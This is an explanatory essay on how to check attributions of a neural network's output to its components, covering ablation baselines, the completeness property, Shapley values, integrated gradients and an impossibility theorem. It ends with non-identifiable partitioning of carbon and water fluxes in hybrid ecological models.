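# Checking attributions to a neural network's components when only the total is known

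## What is a component attribution, and what would make one correct?

A component attribution divides one particular output of a neural network among the parts of the network that computed it, giving each part a score for how much it contributed. These parts, or components, may be attention heads, neurons, whole layers, convolution filters or learned features, and the analyst chooses which. Researchers use the scores to trace errors, to decide which parts of a model to edit or prune, and to test ideas about how the model works. Checking whether the scores are right is much harder than measuring the output, partly because "right" has more than one meaning here.

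### A network as a graph of components

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) treats a trained model as a computation graph. Each node, or component, is a function with its own parameters, each edge carries numbers from one node to the next, and the last step outputs a single number. In a linear model, the components are the weights, each multiplied by its input, and the last step adds the products. Larger models allow several valid graphs. For example, an analyst can divide a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, into attention blocks, single heads or even single parameters. The paper's experiments range from 2,306 convolution filters in a small image classifier to 82,944 rows of weight matrices in a vision transformer.

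The total is the number that the scores divide. It is often the difference between two logits, which are the values a model gives to possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. In a much-studied example from *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The total is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 prompts of this type, the total averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

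GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one word position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts fit together. Every head and every MLP layer adds its output vector to a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the input word. An attention layer is usually described as joining the results of its heads and multiplying them by one matrix, but this is algebraically the same as each head adding its own vector. At the end, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits.

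The total therefore splits into terms. Let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the vectors that the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers add at the last word position. Let d be the direction in the stream that raises "Mary" relative to "John", and σ the number by which the model divides in the rescaling step. Apart from constant terms,

logit difference = (c₁·d + c₂·d + … + cₙ·d) / σ

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the equivalent formula for a language model with 7 billion parameters, and notes that it is linear only if σ is fixed at its value from that run, because σ depends on the whole sum. Direct logit attribution uses each term as its component's score. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes this as projecting each component's output onto the target's unembedding direction. The scores add up to the total, a property known as completeness.

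### The definition by ablation

Shah and colleagues start from a different question: how would the output change if part of the network were disabled? Take an example z and a model with components c₁ to c_N. Choose any subset C' and ablate it, which means overriding those components with some other value. Write f(z, C') for the output that results. The ablation vector v records the choice, with a 0 for every component in C' and a 1 for every other. A component attribution, in their definition, is a set of scores w₁ to w_N and a constant b such that

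f(z, C') ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Nv_N

If there are three components and the second is ablated, v is (1, 0, 1) and the predicted output is b + w₁ + w₃. The prediction is b plus all the scores when nothing is ablated, and b alone when everything is. The scores divide the difference between the intact model's output and b among the components.

This definition is severely restrictive because a component has the same score regardless of which other components are ablated, although the parts of a real network interact in strongly nonlinear ways. Shah and colleagues concede that the linear form is misspecified, but defend it by reporting that the sums predict the effects of ablations well in large vision and language models.

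### Baselines, and what an ablation puts in a component's place

A component's contribution is always relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or state. In an ablation, the replacement value supplies the baseline. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the common choices. Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over inputs from a reference distribution, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input drawn at random from that distribution.

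None of these is neutral. Later components may rely on the average activation of an earlier one as a constant offset, and zeroing the earlier one removes that offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they used means instead. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference distribution. If a head outputs names, its average over suitable prompts still indicates that a name comes next, but not which one. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because one name always occurs twice in their original prompts, and an average over those would have preserved that pattern. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation was significantly less damaging than mean ablation in image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Ahmad, Seth and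 Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, regard all three as uncalibrated points on one scale of how much signal the experimenter removes.

Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement value matters for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They compared the usual ablations with two others. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that, on average, moves the model's predictions least from those of the intact model. Counterfactual ablation inserts the component's value on the same sentence with different names.

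| Ablation | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

Neither zero nor the optimal constant carries any information about the prompt, yet for the median component the optimal constant did about a ninth of the damage that zero did. Li and Janson conclude that the rest of the damage comes from what the replacement value inserts, which they call "spoofing", as opposed to the deletion of information. A spoofed value may lead the later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or in a way that no training input required. The table shows that most of what zero ablation measures in this model depends on the choice of zero as the replacement.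 It does not prove that the optimal ablation figure is a component's true importance, because optimal ablation does the least damage by construction.

For this reason Shah and colleagues warn that ablating a component is not the same as removing it. The later components still run, but on activations from outside their usual distribution. Drawing the replacement from real inputs does not solve the problem, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with a short proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, both lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times r from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each value occurs naturally on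 its own. Their general version covers every shape except a box aligned with the axes, provided the experimenter patches enough samples.

Activations outside the usual distribution can be harmless, for instance when later weights cancel the difference. They can also activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, in which case the experiment measures those pathways. An ablation result means little without the replacement value, the reference distribution and the output metric, which researchers often leave implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the type of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods that search for circuits, the subsets of components and connections thought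 to produce a behaviour.

### How methods arrive at the scores

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) sorts most methods into three families. Perturbation methods change a component and measure the output. For example, activation patching overwrites an activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, while Neuron Shapley averages the effect of adding a neuron to many different subsets of the others. These methods take a lot of compute because every change needs at least one run of the model. Gradient methods estimate the same effects from derivatives. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the normal and the replacement activation by the gradient of the output. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, but the estimate is first-order and can fail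 when the change is large. A variant averages the gradient along a straight line between the two activations, which restores completeness but takes more steps. Linear approximation methods fit the scores by regression. Shah and colleagues' method, COAR, ablates a random 5 or 10% of the components, records the output, repeats this 50,000 to 200,000 times for each example, and then fits the equation above. Direct logit attribution doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families because it only reads off the terms of a sum that the model has already computed.

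### Three senses of "correct"

Zhang and colleagues observe that an attribution may score well on one metric and poorly on another. Some of this disagreement is noise, but some arises because the metrics test different claims.

Two quantities from causal analysis help distinguish the claims, and McGrath and colleagues define both for transformers. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when its activation changes and every other component keeps its value from the intact run. In a transformer with σ fixed, this corresponds to the component's own term in the sum. The ablation effect, which causal analysts call the total effect, is the change in the output when the later components recompute from their altered inputs.

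A score can be correct as an arithmetic share, meaning that it equals the component's term in a sum that produces the total. We can check this with algebra. A score can also be correct as a prediction, if ablating the component, alone or together with others, changes the output by the amount the scores imply. We can check this only by experiment, and the result holds only for the kind of ablation used. In the most demanding sense, an attribution is correct if it accurately describes the computation, including what each part does and under what conditions.

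A toy network from McGrath and colleagues shows that a score can be correct in one sense and wrong in another. The network takes an input u and outputs the sum of two components. The first component outputs u. The second outputs 0 if the first is working normally and u if it is not. When u is 3, the intact network computes 3 + 0 = 3, so the correct arithmetic shares are 3 and 0. If the first component is ablated by setting it to zero, the second outputs 3 and the total is still 3. The ablation changes the total by 0, so the first component's score of 3 is wrong as a prediction of its effect.

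Scoring both components 0 does not work either, because ablating both reduces the output from 3 to 0. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 3, and no linear formula reproduces all four combinations. The best least-squares fit gives each component a score of 1.5, with a constant of 0.75, and is off by 0.75 in every case. The right account of this network is that the second component is a backup for the first, and none of these pairs of scores expresses that. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads normally do not copy the right name to the output but do so when the usual heads are ablated.

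An account of how a model computes its output includes more than a list of scores. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They assign these steps to 26 heads in seven classes. The heads that discard the duplicate change which positions the output heads attend to. An attribution by direct effect gives most of the credit to a few heads in the last layers and would miss this step almost entirely. Ablation can show that the step matters, but not what it consists of. Wang and colleagues' account did better than a simpler circuit on their own tests but failed the hardest one. Passing would not have proved it correct, because an intervention can produce the output that a hypothesis predicts through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, as Grant and colleagues show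 with constructed cases.

### Two kinds of missing ground truth

Ground truth means knowledge of the correct parts that does not come from the attribution method under test. Trained networks lack it even though data about them is plentiful. McGrath and colleagues call this situation almost the opposite of most causal analysis in the real world. The analyst knows every parameter, can read every activation at once and can intervene as often as desired, but does not know what the parameters mean and has no reason to prefer one unit of analysis over another. Shah and colleagues note that the computation graph itself is a trivial answer to the question of how the components combine. That answer is correct but uninformative. Nobody has a record of the true division of credit, and a true division may not exist until someone specifies which sense of "correct" is meant.

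Models of physical systems lack something more ordinary, a measurement of each part. Suppose that a network predicts the daily flow of a river as the sum of surface runoff and groundwater, and that its training data contain only the total flow at a gauge. On any given day, each part was a definite volume of water that field instruments or chemical tracers could have estimated, but usually nobody took the measurement. The network's arithmetic gives each part's exact share of the prediction, but those shares can still be wrong about the river. A new measurement can show whether they are, at least for the place and day it covers. No such instrument exists for the heads of GPT-2 small, and their activations are already completely known, so further readings would not show whether an attribution is correct.

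## Why can parts that add up to the right total still be wrong?

Completeness is easy to check, but it is a weak test, because it is one equation with many unknowns. For a network with N components, let φ₁ to φ_N be the scores, f(x) the output on an example x, and f(x′) the output at the baseline. The scores are complete if

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N = f(x) − f(x′)

If scores satisfy this equation, they still satisfy it after we add 100 to φ₁ and subtract 100 from φ₂, because the sum doesn't change. An analyst could even choose all but one of the scores at random and set the last one to make up the difference, so the equation leaves N − 1 scores free. In GPT-2 small, the embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 MLP layers make 157 terms, so 156 of the scores for the logit difference are free. Checking more examples doesn't help, because each one adds a single equation and another N unknown scores.

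### Two redundant components

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that do the same job. The output is 0 when both are off and 10 when either or both are on. The baseline is both off, so the total to divide is 10.

Leave-one-out scoring gives each component a score equal to the drop in output when that component alone is ablated. Each drop is 0 because the other component is enough on its own, so the scores are (0, 0). The Shapley value gives (5, 5), as the next part explains. The split (15, −5) doesn't come from any method and is included only for comparison. The predicted drop from ablating a set of components is the sum of their scores.

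| | Sum of scores | Drop after ablating A | Drop after ablating B | Drop after ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Arbitrary split (15, −5) | 10 | 15 | −5 | 10 |

The Shapley scores add up to the total, but they predict that removing one component will lower the output by 5, when the actual drop is 0. The arbitrary split is worse, since it implies that the output would rise by 5 without B. Both sets of scores pass a sum check, while the leave-one-out scores fail it, even though they are the only ones in the table that correctly predict the effect of each single ablation.

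The last column shows why. When we read scores as predictions, completeness only requires them to be right when every component is ablated. With N components there are 2^N − 1 ways to ablate at least one, and the sum check covers only one of those ways. As with the backup component that McGrath and colleagues describe, no pair of scores could predict all three drops correctly.

### Why some methods always add up

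The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides what a group of players earns together. Applied to components, it starts with everything off and switches the components on one at a time. Each component gets credit for the change in output at its turn, and its score is the average of these credits over all possible orders. In the example, if A comes first, the output rises from 0 to 10 and A gets 10, and then B adds nothing. If B comes first, B gets 10 and A gets nothing. The averages are 5 and 5. In general,

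φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of components that excludes j, and f(S) is the output when only the components in S are on. SHAP, the best-known version for input features, fills in the features that are "off" with values from a baseline distribution.

Within any one order, each credit is the change in output when one more component is turned on. The credits therefore add up to the difference between the output with everything on and the output with everything off, however the output changes along the way. Averaging the credits across orders keeps the same total, even if the orders are weighted unequally. If the order that starts with A counted nine times as much as the other, the scores would be (9, 1), which also add up to 10.

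Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, derive completeness directly from the formula. When they add up all the scores, the coefficients on each partly switched-on network's output cancel. In the example, the output with only A on has a coefficient of +½ in A's score and −½ in B's. If an analyst misread this output as 1,000 instead of 10, the Shapley scores would be 500 and −490, but they would still add up to 10.

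Integrated gradients reaches the total by a different route. It moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, and adds up the gradient on the way:

φ_j = (x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

By the chain rule, the sum of these terms over all j is the rate at which f changes along the line. Integrating that rate from one end to the other gives the difference between the values of f at the ends, which is the total. The argument requires only that the network be smooth enough. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original completeness claim for integrated gradients is false in general, but that it holds if, for example, f is continuously differentiable. The output 10 · max(a, b) has no partial derivatives where a = b. This is true at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the scores depend on the software's convention.

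To apply integrated gradients to the two redundant components, A and B, we need to know the output when they are partly on. Let a and b run from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and let the output be 10(a + b − ab), which gives the right value in all four on/off states. Integrated gradients then gives (5, 5). Now subtract 60a(1 − a)b from the output. This term is zero whenever A is fully on or fully off, so no on/off ablation can detect it, but integrated gradients now gives (15, −5). The split that looked arbitrary is therefore the exact attribution for a network that matches the original in every on/off ablation.

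A complete attribution can also describe the model accurately but mislead people about the data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second sensor records only the same noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the signal is 10 and the noise is 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the sensors scores of 13 and −3, which add up to the model's output of 10. The second sensor gets a non-zero score even though its reading has no statistical association with the signal. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the Shapley value and integrated gradients among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores.

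### What a sum check can catch

Exact integrated gradients always adds up to the total, so any gap between the sum and the total must come from the computation. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, which introduces quadrature error. In *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap, called the completeness error, exactly equals the quadrature error of the integral along the path. They add up the approximate scores to get a finite-step estimate of the integral of f's rate of change, then subtract the integral's true value, f(x) − f(x′).

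For the output 10(a + b − ab), the rate of change along the line is 20(1 − α). Four equal steps, each using the gradient at its end, give a and b scores of 3.75 each. The scores sum to 7.5 and the true total is 10, so the completeness error is 2.5. With 50 steps, the sum is 9.8. An analyst can therefore use the completeness error to decide how many steps are enough to bring the sum close to the total.

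But the result concerns only the sum, and errors in individual scores can cancel. For f = a² − b² on the same line, the exact scores are 1 and −1, but a single step that uses the gradient at the end gives 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 0, so the completeness error is zero even though each approximate score is twice the exact one.

Feng and colleagues then removed the quadrature error by building a graph neural network, which processes data made of linked nodes, entirely from polynomial operations. The polynomial's degree determines how many gradient evaluations an exact integral needs. Eight were enough for their four-block network, and the completeness error fell to the level of ordinary rounding. They also tested whether the highest-scoring nodes mattered to the prediction by masking those nodes or keeping only them. Standard integrated gradients did almost exactly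 as well as the exact version on the same networks. This is unsurprising because both methods aim at the same quantity, but it indicates that once the numerical error is small, reducing it further does little to make the parts more useful. The researchers acknowledge that exact integration does not guarantee agreement with ground truth.

A sum check also reveals missing terms, unless they cancel each other out. If an analyst divides GPT-2 small's logit difference among the heads and forgets the MLP layers, the sum will differ from the total by exactly the MLP layers' contribution.

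Leave-one-out scores can fall short of the total even when there is no numerical error or missing component. In the redundancy example, the gap of 10 comes from the interaction between A and B, so it is useful evidence about the network. An analyst who splits the gap evenly between them to make the scores add up to the total gets (5, 5) and loses that evidence.

### Why completeness needs a baseline

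*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a short proof that scores can't always add up to the output itself if a feature that never affects the output must have a score of zero. If a model outputs 7 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every score must be 0, but the scores would have to add up to 7. Subtracting the baseline output removes the contradiction, because the total is then 7 − 7 = 0.

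For some baselines, the total is 0, so a complete attribution has nothing to divide. In the redundancy example, this happens when the baseline is the state with A off and B on, because the output there is already 10.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that completeness conflicts with a more local rule, which says that a feature should score zero if small changes to it don't change the output near the example. Suppose that a model outputs 1 when its first input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, and that the baseline is negative. When the first input is 50, small changes to any feature don't change the output, so the local rule requires all the scores to be zero, while completeness requires them to add up to 1.

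### The impossibility theorem

This conflict between a model's behaviour near an example and its behaviour at a distant baseline is the basis of a much more general theorem, which Bilodeau and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The theorem considers a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one input feature moves by up to δ from its current value. A loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of approval. The user has two hypotheses about the model's behaviour within this range, a null and an alternative, and must decide between them from the attribution scores alone.

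Two probabilities measure how well the user does. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for each. A coin flip has 0.5 for each, and always rejecting the null gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For any rule that ignores the model, specificity equals 1 − sensitivity. The theorem states that for every attribution method that is complete and linear, and every rule based on its scores,

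specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In other words, the user has no guarantee of doing better than a guess.

"Complete" means the same as before, except that the baseline output may be an average over a distribution of inputs. "Linear" is a condition on the method, not the model. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must be the one the method would give it if its function were the whole model. SHAP satisfies both conditions, and so does integrated gradients when the model is smooth enough.

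The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on the part outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that follow either hypothesis inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it.

Moderately sized networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them complete and linear methods give the right answer.

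In the proof, the model depends on a single feature, so a complete method must give that feature a score equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The model's behaviour near x determines the output at x but not the average, because part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. The second assumption lets us change the model's slope there, so we can give the feature any score we like without altering the model's behaviour near x.

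For example, let x be 2, the baseline 0 and the neighbourhood the interval from 1 to 3. Throughout this interval, the model 1 + |x − 1| rises and the model 3 − |x − 1| falls. Both output 2 at x and 2 at the baseline, so both get a score of 0. A user who rejects the null with probability q when the score is 0 will do so with the same probability for both models. Specificity is then at most 1 − q and sensitivity at most q, which gives the bound.

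A worst-case result doesn't show whether the networks people train are bad cases. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. First, they analyse simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and prove that for a range of baselines the score has the opposite sign to the slope at x in 25% to 50% of cases. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and found the true local behaviour by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing on images. However, the image tests scored single pixels, and people more often interpret whole regions.

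They recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### From input features to components

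Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for input features, and extending it to components is an inference. The natural way to extend it is to cut the network at some layer and treat the activations there as inputs to the rest of the network. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls such a cut a slice. The proof would then apply to the part of the network after the cut if several further assumptions hold.

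For the theorem to apply, the components must lie side by side at the cut, so that we can change one without changing the others. A head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9 fail this condition because the later head's output depends on the earlier one's. Each activation must also be able to vary continuously, with a baseline that sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood of interest. Finally, the layers after the cut must be able to form the piecewise linear functions in the proof. A stack of ReLU layers can form them, but attention and rescaling in a transformer are not piecewise linear and may only approximate them. After the last layer, with the rescaling factor fixed, the rest of the computation is linear and the theorem does not apply. Heads also output vectors instead of single numbers, so they would need the paper's version of the theorem for groups of features.

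Even then, the result would concern small changes to an activation, whereas an ablation replaces the activation with its baseline value. If a component does not interact with any other, a complete and linear method predicts the effect of ablating it exactly. Interactions make such predictions fail, and two components are enough to show this without a theorem. All three networks in this table output 0 with both components off and 10 with both on.

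| How A and B combine | Output with one on | Shapley scores | Drop after ablating one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 10 | (5, 5) | 0 |
| Their outputs add | 5 | (5, 5) | 5 |
| The network needs both | 0 | (5, 5) | 10 |

An analyst who has only the scores cannot tell these networks apart. A regression fitted to all four on/off states also gives each component 5 in all three networks, although its constant and errors differ between them.

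### Should the scores have to add up?

The case for completeness is strongest in sharing out money, where the Shapley value began. Suppose two towns can use a well that costs 10 to dig, whether one or both use it. These are the same numbers as for the redundant components. If each town pays only the extra cost of including it when the other is already paying, both pay nothing and the well can't be dug. Payments of 5 and 5 cover the bill. Any acceptable split has to add up to 10, and choosing one is a question of fairness, since there is no hidden fact about how much of the cost each town caused. Completeness alone would still allow one town to pay 15 and the other to receive 5, so fairness requires further conditions, such as equal treatment of towns in the same position.

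People who think of attribution as dividing credit can make the same argument about a network. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* reports that the inventors of integrated gradients described attribution as assigning blame or credit for the output. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* points out a practical advantage of completeness, that it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the model's output. That paper adds up the Shapley scores of all the features derived from one physiological signal, because averaging them would break the link with the total.

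Leino and colleagues reject completeness as a general requirement. They distinguish attribution, meaning how much of the output belongs to a neuron, from influence, meaning how sensitive the output is to that neuron. They measure influence by averaging the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron over a chosen set of inputs, and these averages need not add up to any particular total. Critics had objected that such measures give unintuitive results, but they were assuming completeness, and there is no obvious reason why a sensitivity should be a share of a total.

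They add that completeness is optional even in game theory, and cite Philip Straffin's analysis of two indices of voting power. Only one of the indices is complete, and the right choice between them depends on how independently the voters act. The incomplete one, the Banzhaf index, averages a voter's effect over every combination of the other votes, with equal weight. If any one of three redundant components is enough to produce an output of 10, the Shapley value gives each component 3.33. The Banzhaf calculation gives each one 2.5, because a component makes a difference only when both of the others are off, which is one case in four. The Banzhaf scores add up to 7.5 rather than 10, but each is exactly the average effect of switching that component on when coin flips decide whether the others are on.

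Leino and colleagues used influence to select neurons in one layer of VGG16, an image classifier, and discarded the rest of the layer. The reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaw images, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% when they selected neurons by activation level. None of the three networks produced false positives. Leino and colleagues chose the number of neurons that gave the best result, and did not compare influence with a complete measure of the same neurons. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an incomplete measure can be useful, but not that it is better than a complete one.

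Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that completeness and the conditions usually imposed with it leave too little room for methods to differ. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give unused features a score of zero and respond smoothly to changes in the model. They prove that the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder no larger than a multiple of the model's greatest curvature. These methods must nearly agree on a model that is close to linear, so their agreement there is not independent evidence that the scores are right.

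## What happens when a network learns its parts from the total alone?

Scientists build some networks with a separate branch for each physical quantity. The last step adds or subtracts the branches' outputs, and all the branches are trained together until the result matches a measured total. As with runoff and groundwater in the river example, the parts always combine to give the network's output, but they may not match the quantities they stand for.

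The main example is the exchange of carbon dioxide between an ecosystem and the air. Plants take in the gas through photosynthesis, while plants, animals and microbes release it through respiration. Sensors on a tower above the vegetation track the gas in passing eddies of air, a technique known as eddy covariance, and give the balance for each half hour. This balance is the net ecosystem exchange, or NEE:

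NEE = respiration − photosynthesis

A negative value means that the ecosystem is absorbing carbon. All fluxes below are in the usual unit, micromoles of carbon dioxide per square metre per second. NEE is −6 whether photosynthesis is 10 and respiration is 4, or photosynthesis is 13 and respiration is 7, so the tower's record is the same in both cases. The split matters for forecasts. *Intercomparison of methods to estimate gross primary production* notes that climate change may be speeding up both processes, but nobody knows at what rates, or how far one will offset the other.

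### Two branches and one measurement

In *Partitioning net carbon dioxide fluxes into photosynthesis and respiration using neural networks* (2020), Tramontana, Migliavacca and colleagues trained a network with two branches on data from 36 towers. The respiration branch receives air and soil temperature, soil moisture, wind, the time of year and average nighttime NEE. The photosynthesis branch receives sunlight, air dryness, air temperature, soil moisture, wind and a few seasonal variables. It computes how efficiently the plants use light and multiplies this by the incoming sunlight, so its output is zero in the dark. The last neuron has no constant and fixed weights of +1 for respiration and −1 for photosynthesis, so it computes the equation for NEE exactly. Training compares only this result with the measurements.

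Adding the same shift h to the outputs of both branches therefore leaves NEE and the training loss unchanged. The shift can differ from one half hour to the next, as long as both parts stay positive and both branches can compute it. Earth scientists call this ambiguity equifinality, and statisticians call it non-identifiability.

This ambiguity causes practical problems during training. Glauch, Kroker and colleagues (2026), in *A process-informed deep learning biosphere model for ecosystem carbon flux partitioning*, built a similar two-branch network for 32 European sites and added satellite images and maps of the area that each tower measures. They struggled to get training to converge because many daytime combinations of photosynthesis and respiration give the same NEE, and more complex architectures made this worse. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Hybrid Modeling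 with Double Machine Learning* that Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained a network like Tramontana's from different random starting weights and got different fluxes, most clearly in extreme conditions.

For each site and year, Tramontana and colleagues carried out 625 training runs and averaged the five networks that best predicted NEE. This removes poor fits, but it cannot distinguish the right split from a wrong one that predicts NEE equally well.

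More data of the same kind does not always help either. Smith, Johnson and Thomas (2021), in *Assessing Ecosystem State Space Models*, distinguish parameters that the data contain too little information to estimate from parameters that the model's structure makes inseparable. In their forest model, plants immediately respire a fraction p of their photosynthesis G, so the amount that enters NEE is G(1 − p). This amount is 6 when G is 10 and p is 0.4, and also when G is 12 and p is 0.5. To diagnose such cases, they use data cloning, which means copying the dataset many times and refitting the model to simulate an unlimited supply of the same evidence. As copies are added, the range of plausible values shrinks towards a point for parameters that the evidence can determine, but stays wide for inseparable ones.

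### A temperature effect that can change places

Cohrs and colleagues give a clear derivation for respiration alone. Ecologists often describe its response to temperature with the formula

respiration = B · Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

where B is the base respiration, T is the air temperature, T_ref is a reference temperature and Q₁₀ is the temperature sensitivity. A Q₁₀ of 1.5 means that respiration increases by half with every 10 degrees of warming. In a hybrid model, which combines a formula like this with machine learning, a neural network computes B from other variables and Q₁₀ is a single number that the training adjusts along with the network's weights. The formula is a product, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum of two terms, one for the base and one for temperature.

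The trouble starts if the network that computes B also receives the temperature. For any positive number c,

B · Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10) = [B · c^((T − T_ref)/10)] · (Q₁₀/c)^((T − T_ref)/10)

The two powers of c cancel. A flexible network can learn the expression in square brackets as its base respiration, and the model will then give Q₁₀/c as the temperature sensitivity. For example, if the true Q₁₀ is 1.5, the true base is a constant 2, and c is 0.75, the model's sensitivity is 1.5/0.75 = 2.

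| T − T_ref | True base × temperature factor | Model's base × temperature factor | Respiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 × 0.67 | 2.67 × 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| +10 | 2 × 1.5 | 1.5 × 2 | 3 |

The predictions are identical at every temperature, so the error appears only when someone uses a part on its own. A forecaster who took the sensitivity of 2 and kept the base at 2 would predict a respiration of 4 instead of 3 after 10 degrees of warming.

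Cohrs and colleagues tested this situation with synthetic data. They took real air temperatures from a tower at Neustift in Austria, calculated a base respiration that followed the seasons, set Q₁₀ to 1.5 and added noise. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 100 datasets and trained a small network and Q₁₀ together, which is usually called end-to-end training. When the network received temperature as an input for estimating the base respiration, the average estimate of Q₁₀ was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size. The estimates varied widely, and more data hardly narrowed the spread.

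Any positive value would have fitted the data equally well, so this range came from the starting value, the network's built-in tendencies and the first steps of training. Cohrs and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake it for a genuine estimate. The starting values were drawn from a narrow distribution centred on 1.5, so training began close to the right answer and moved away from it.

When the base did not take temperature as an input, the end-to-end estimates approached 1.5 as the sample grew. Dropout, which randomly disables connections during training to prevent overfitting, brought the estimates closer to 1.5 when the base included temperature, but pushed them too high in small samples when it did not. A general-purpose restriction like dropout can narrow the choice among equally good fits, but it is not based on ecology and can bias a parameter that the data would otherwise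 determine.

The same pattern appeared in real night-time measurements from Neustift, where respiration was known but its division into base and temperature effect was not known. Over 100 random starts, the end-to-end estimate of Q₁₀ averaged about 1.3 when the base excluded temperature and about 2.8 when the base included it. Individual estimates ranged from 1 to 2 in the first case and from 2.5 to 3.5 in the second.

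### Why agreement between random starts is weak evidence

Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* that a network retrained from several random starts can give similar answers even when the data do not determine the answer. Modellers often take such a narrow spread as a sign that the data do. The team studied evapotranspiration, the water that land loses to the air, which is the sum of transpiration through leaves, evaporation from soil and evaporation from wet leaves. Their hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles learns from several kinds of observation, but these include only total evapotranspiration, not its three parts.

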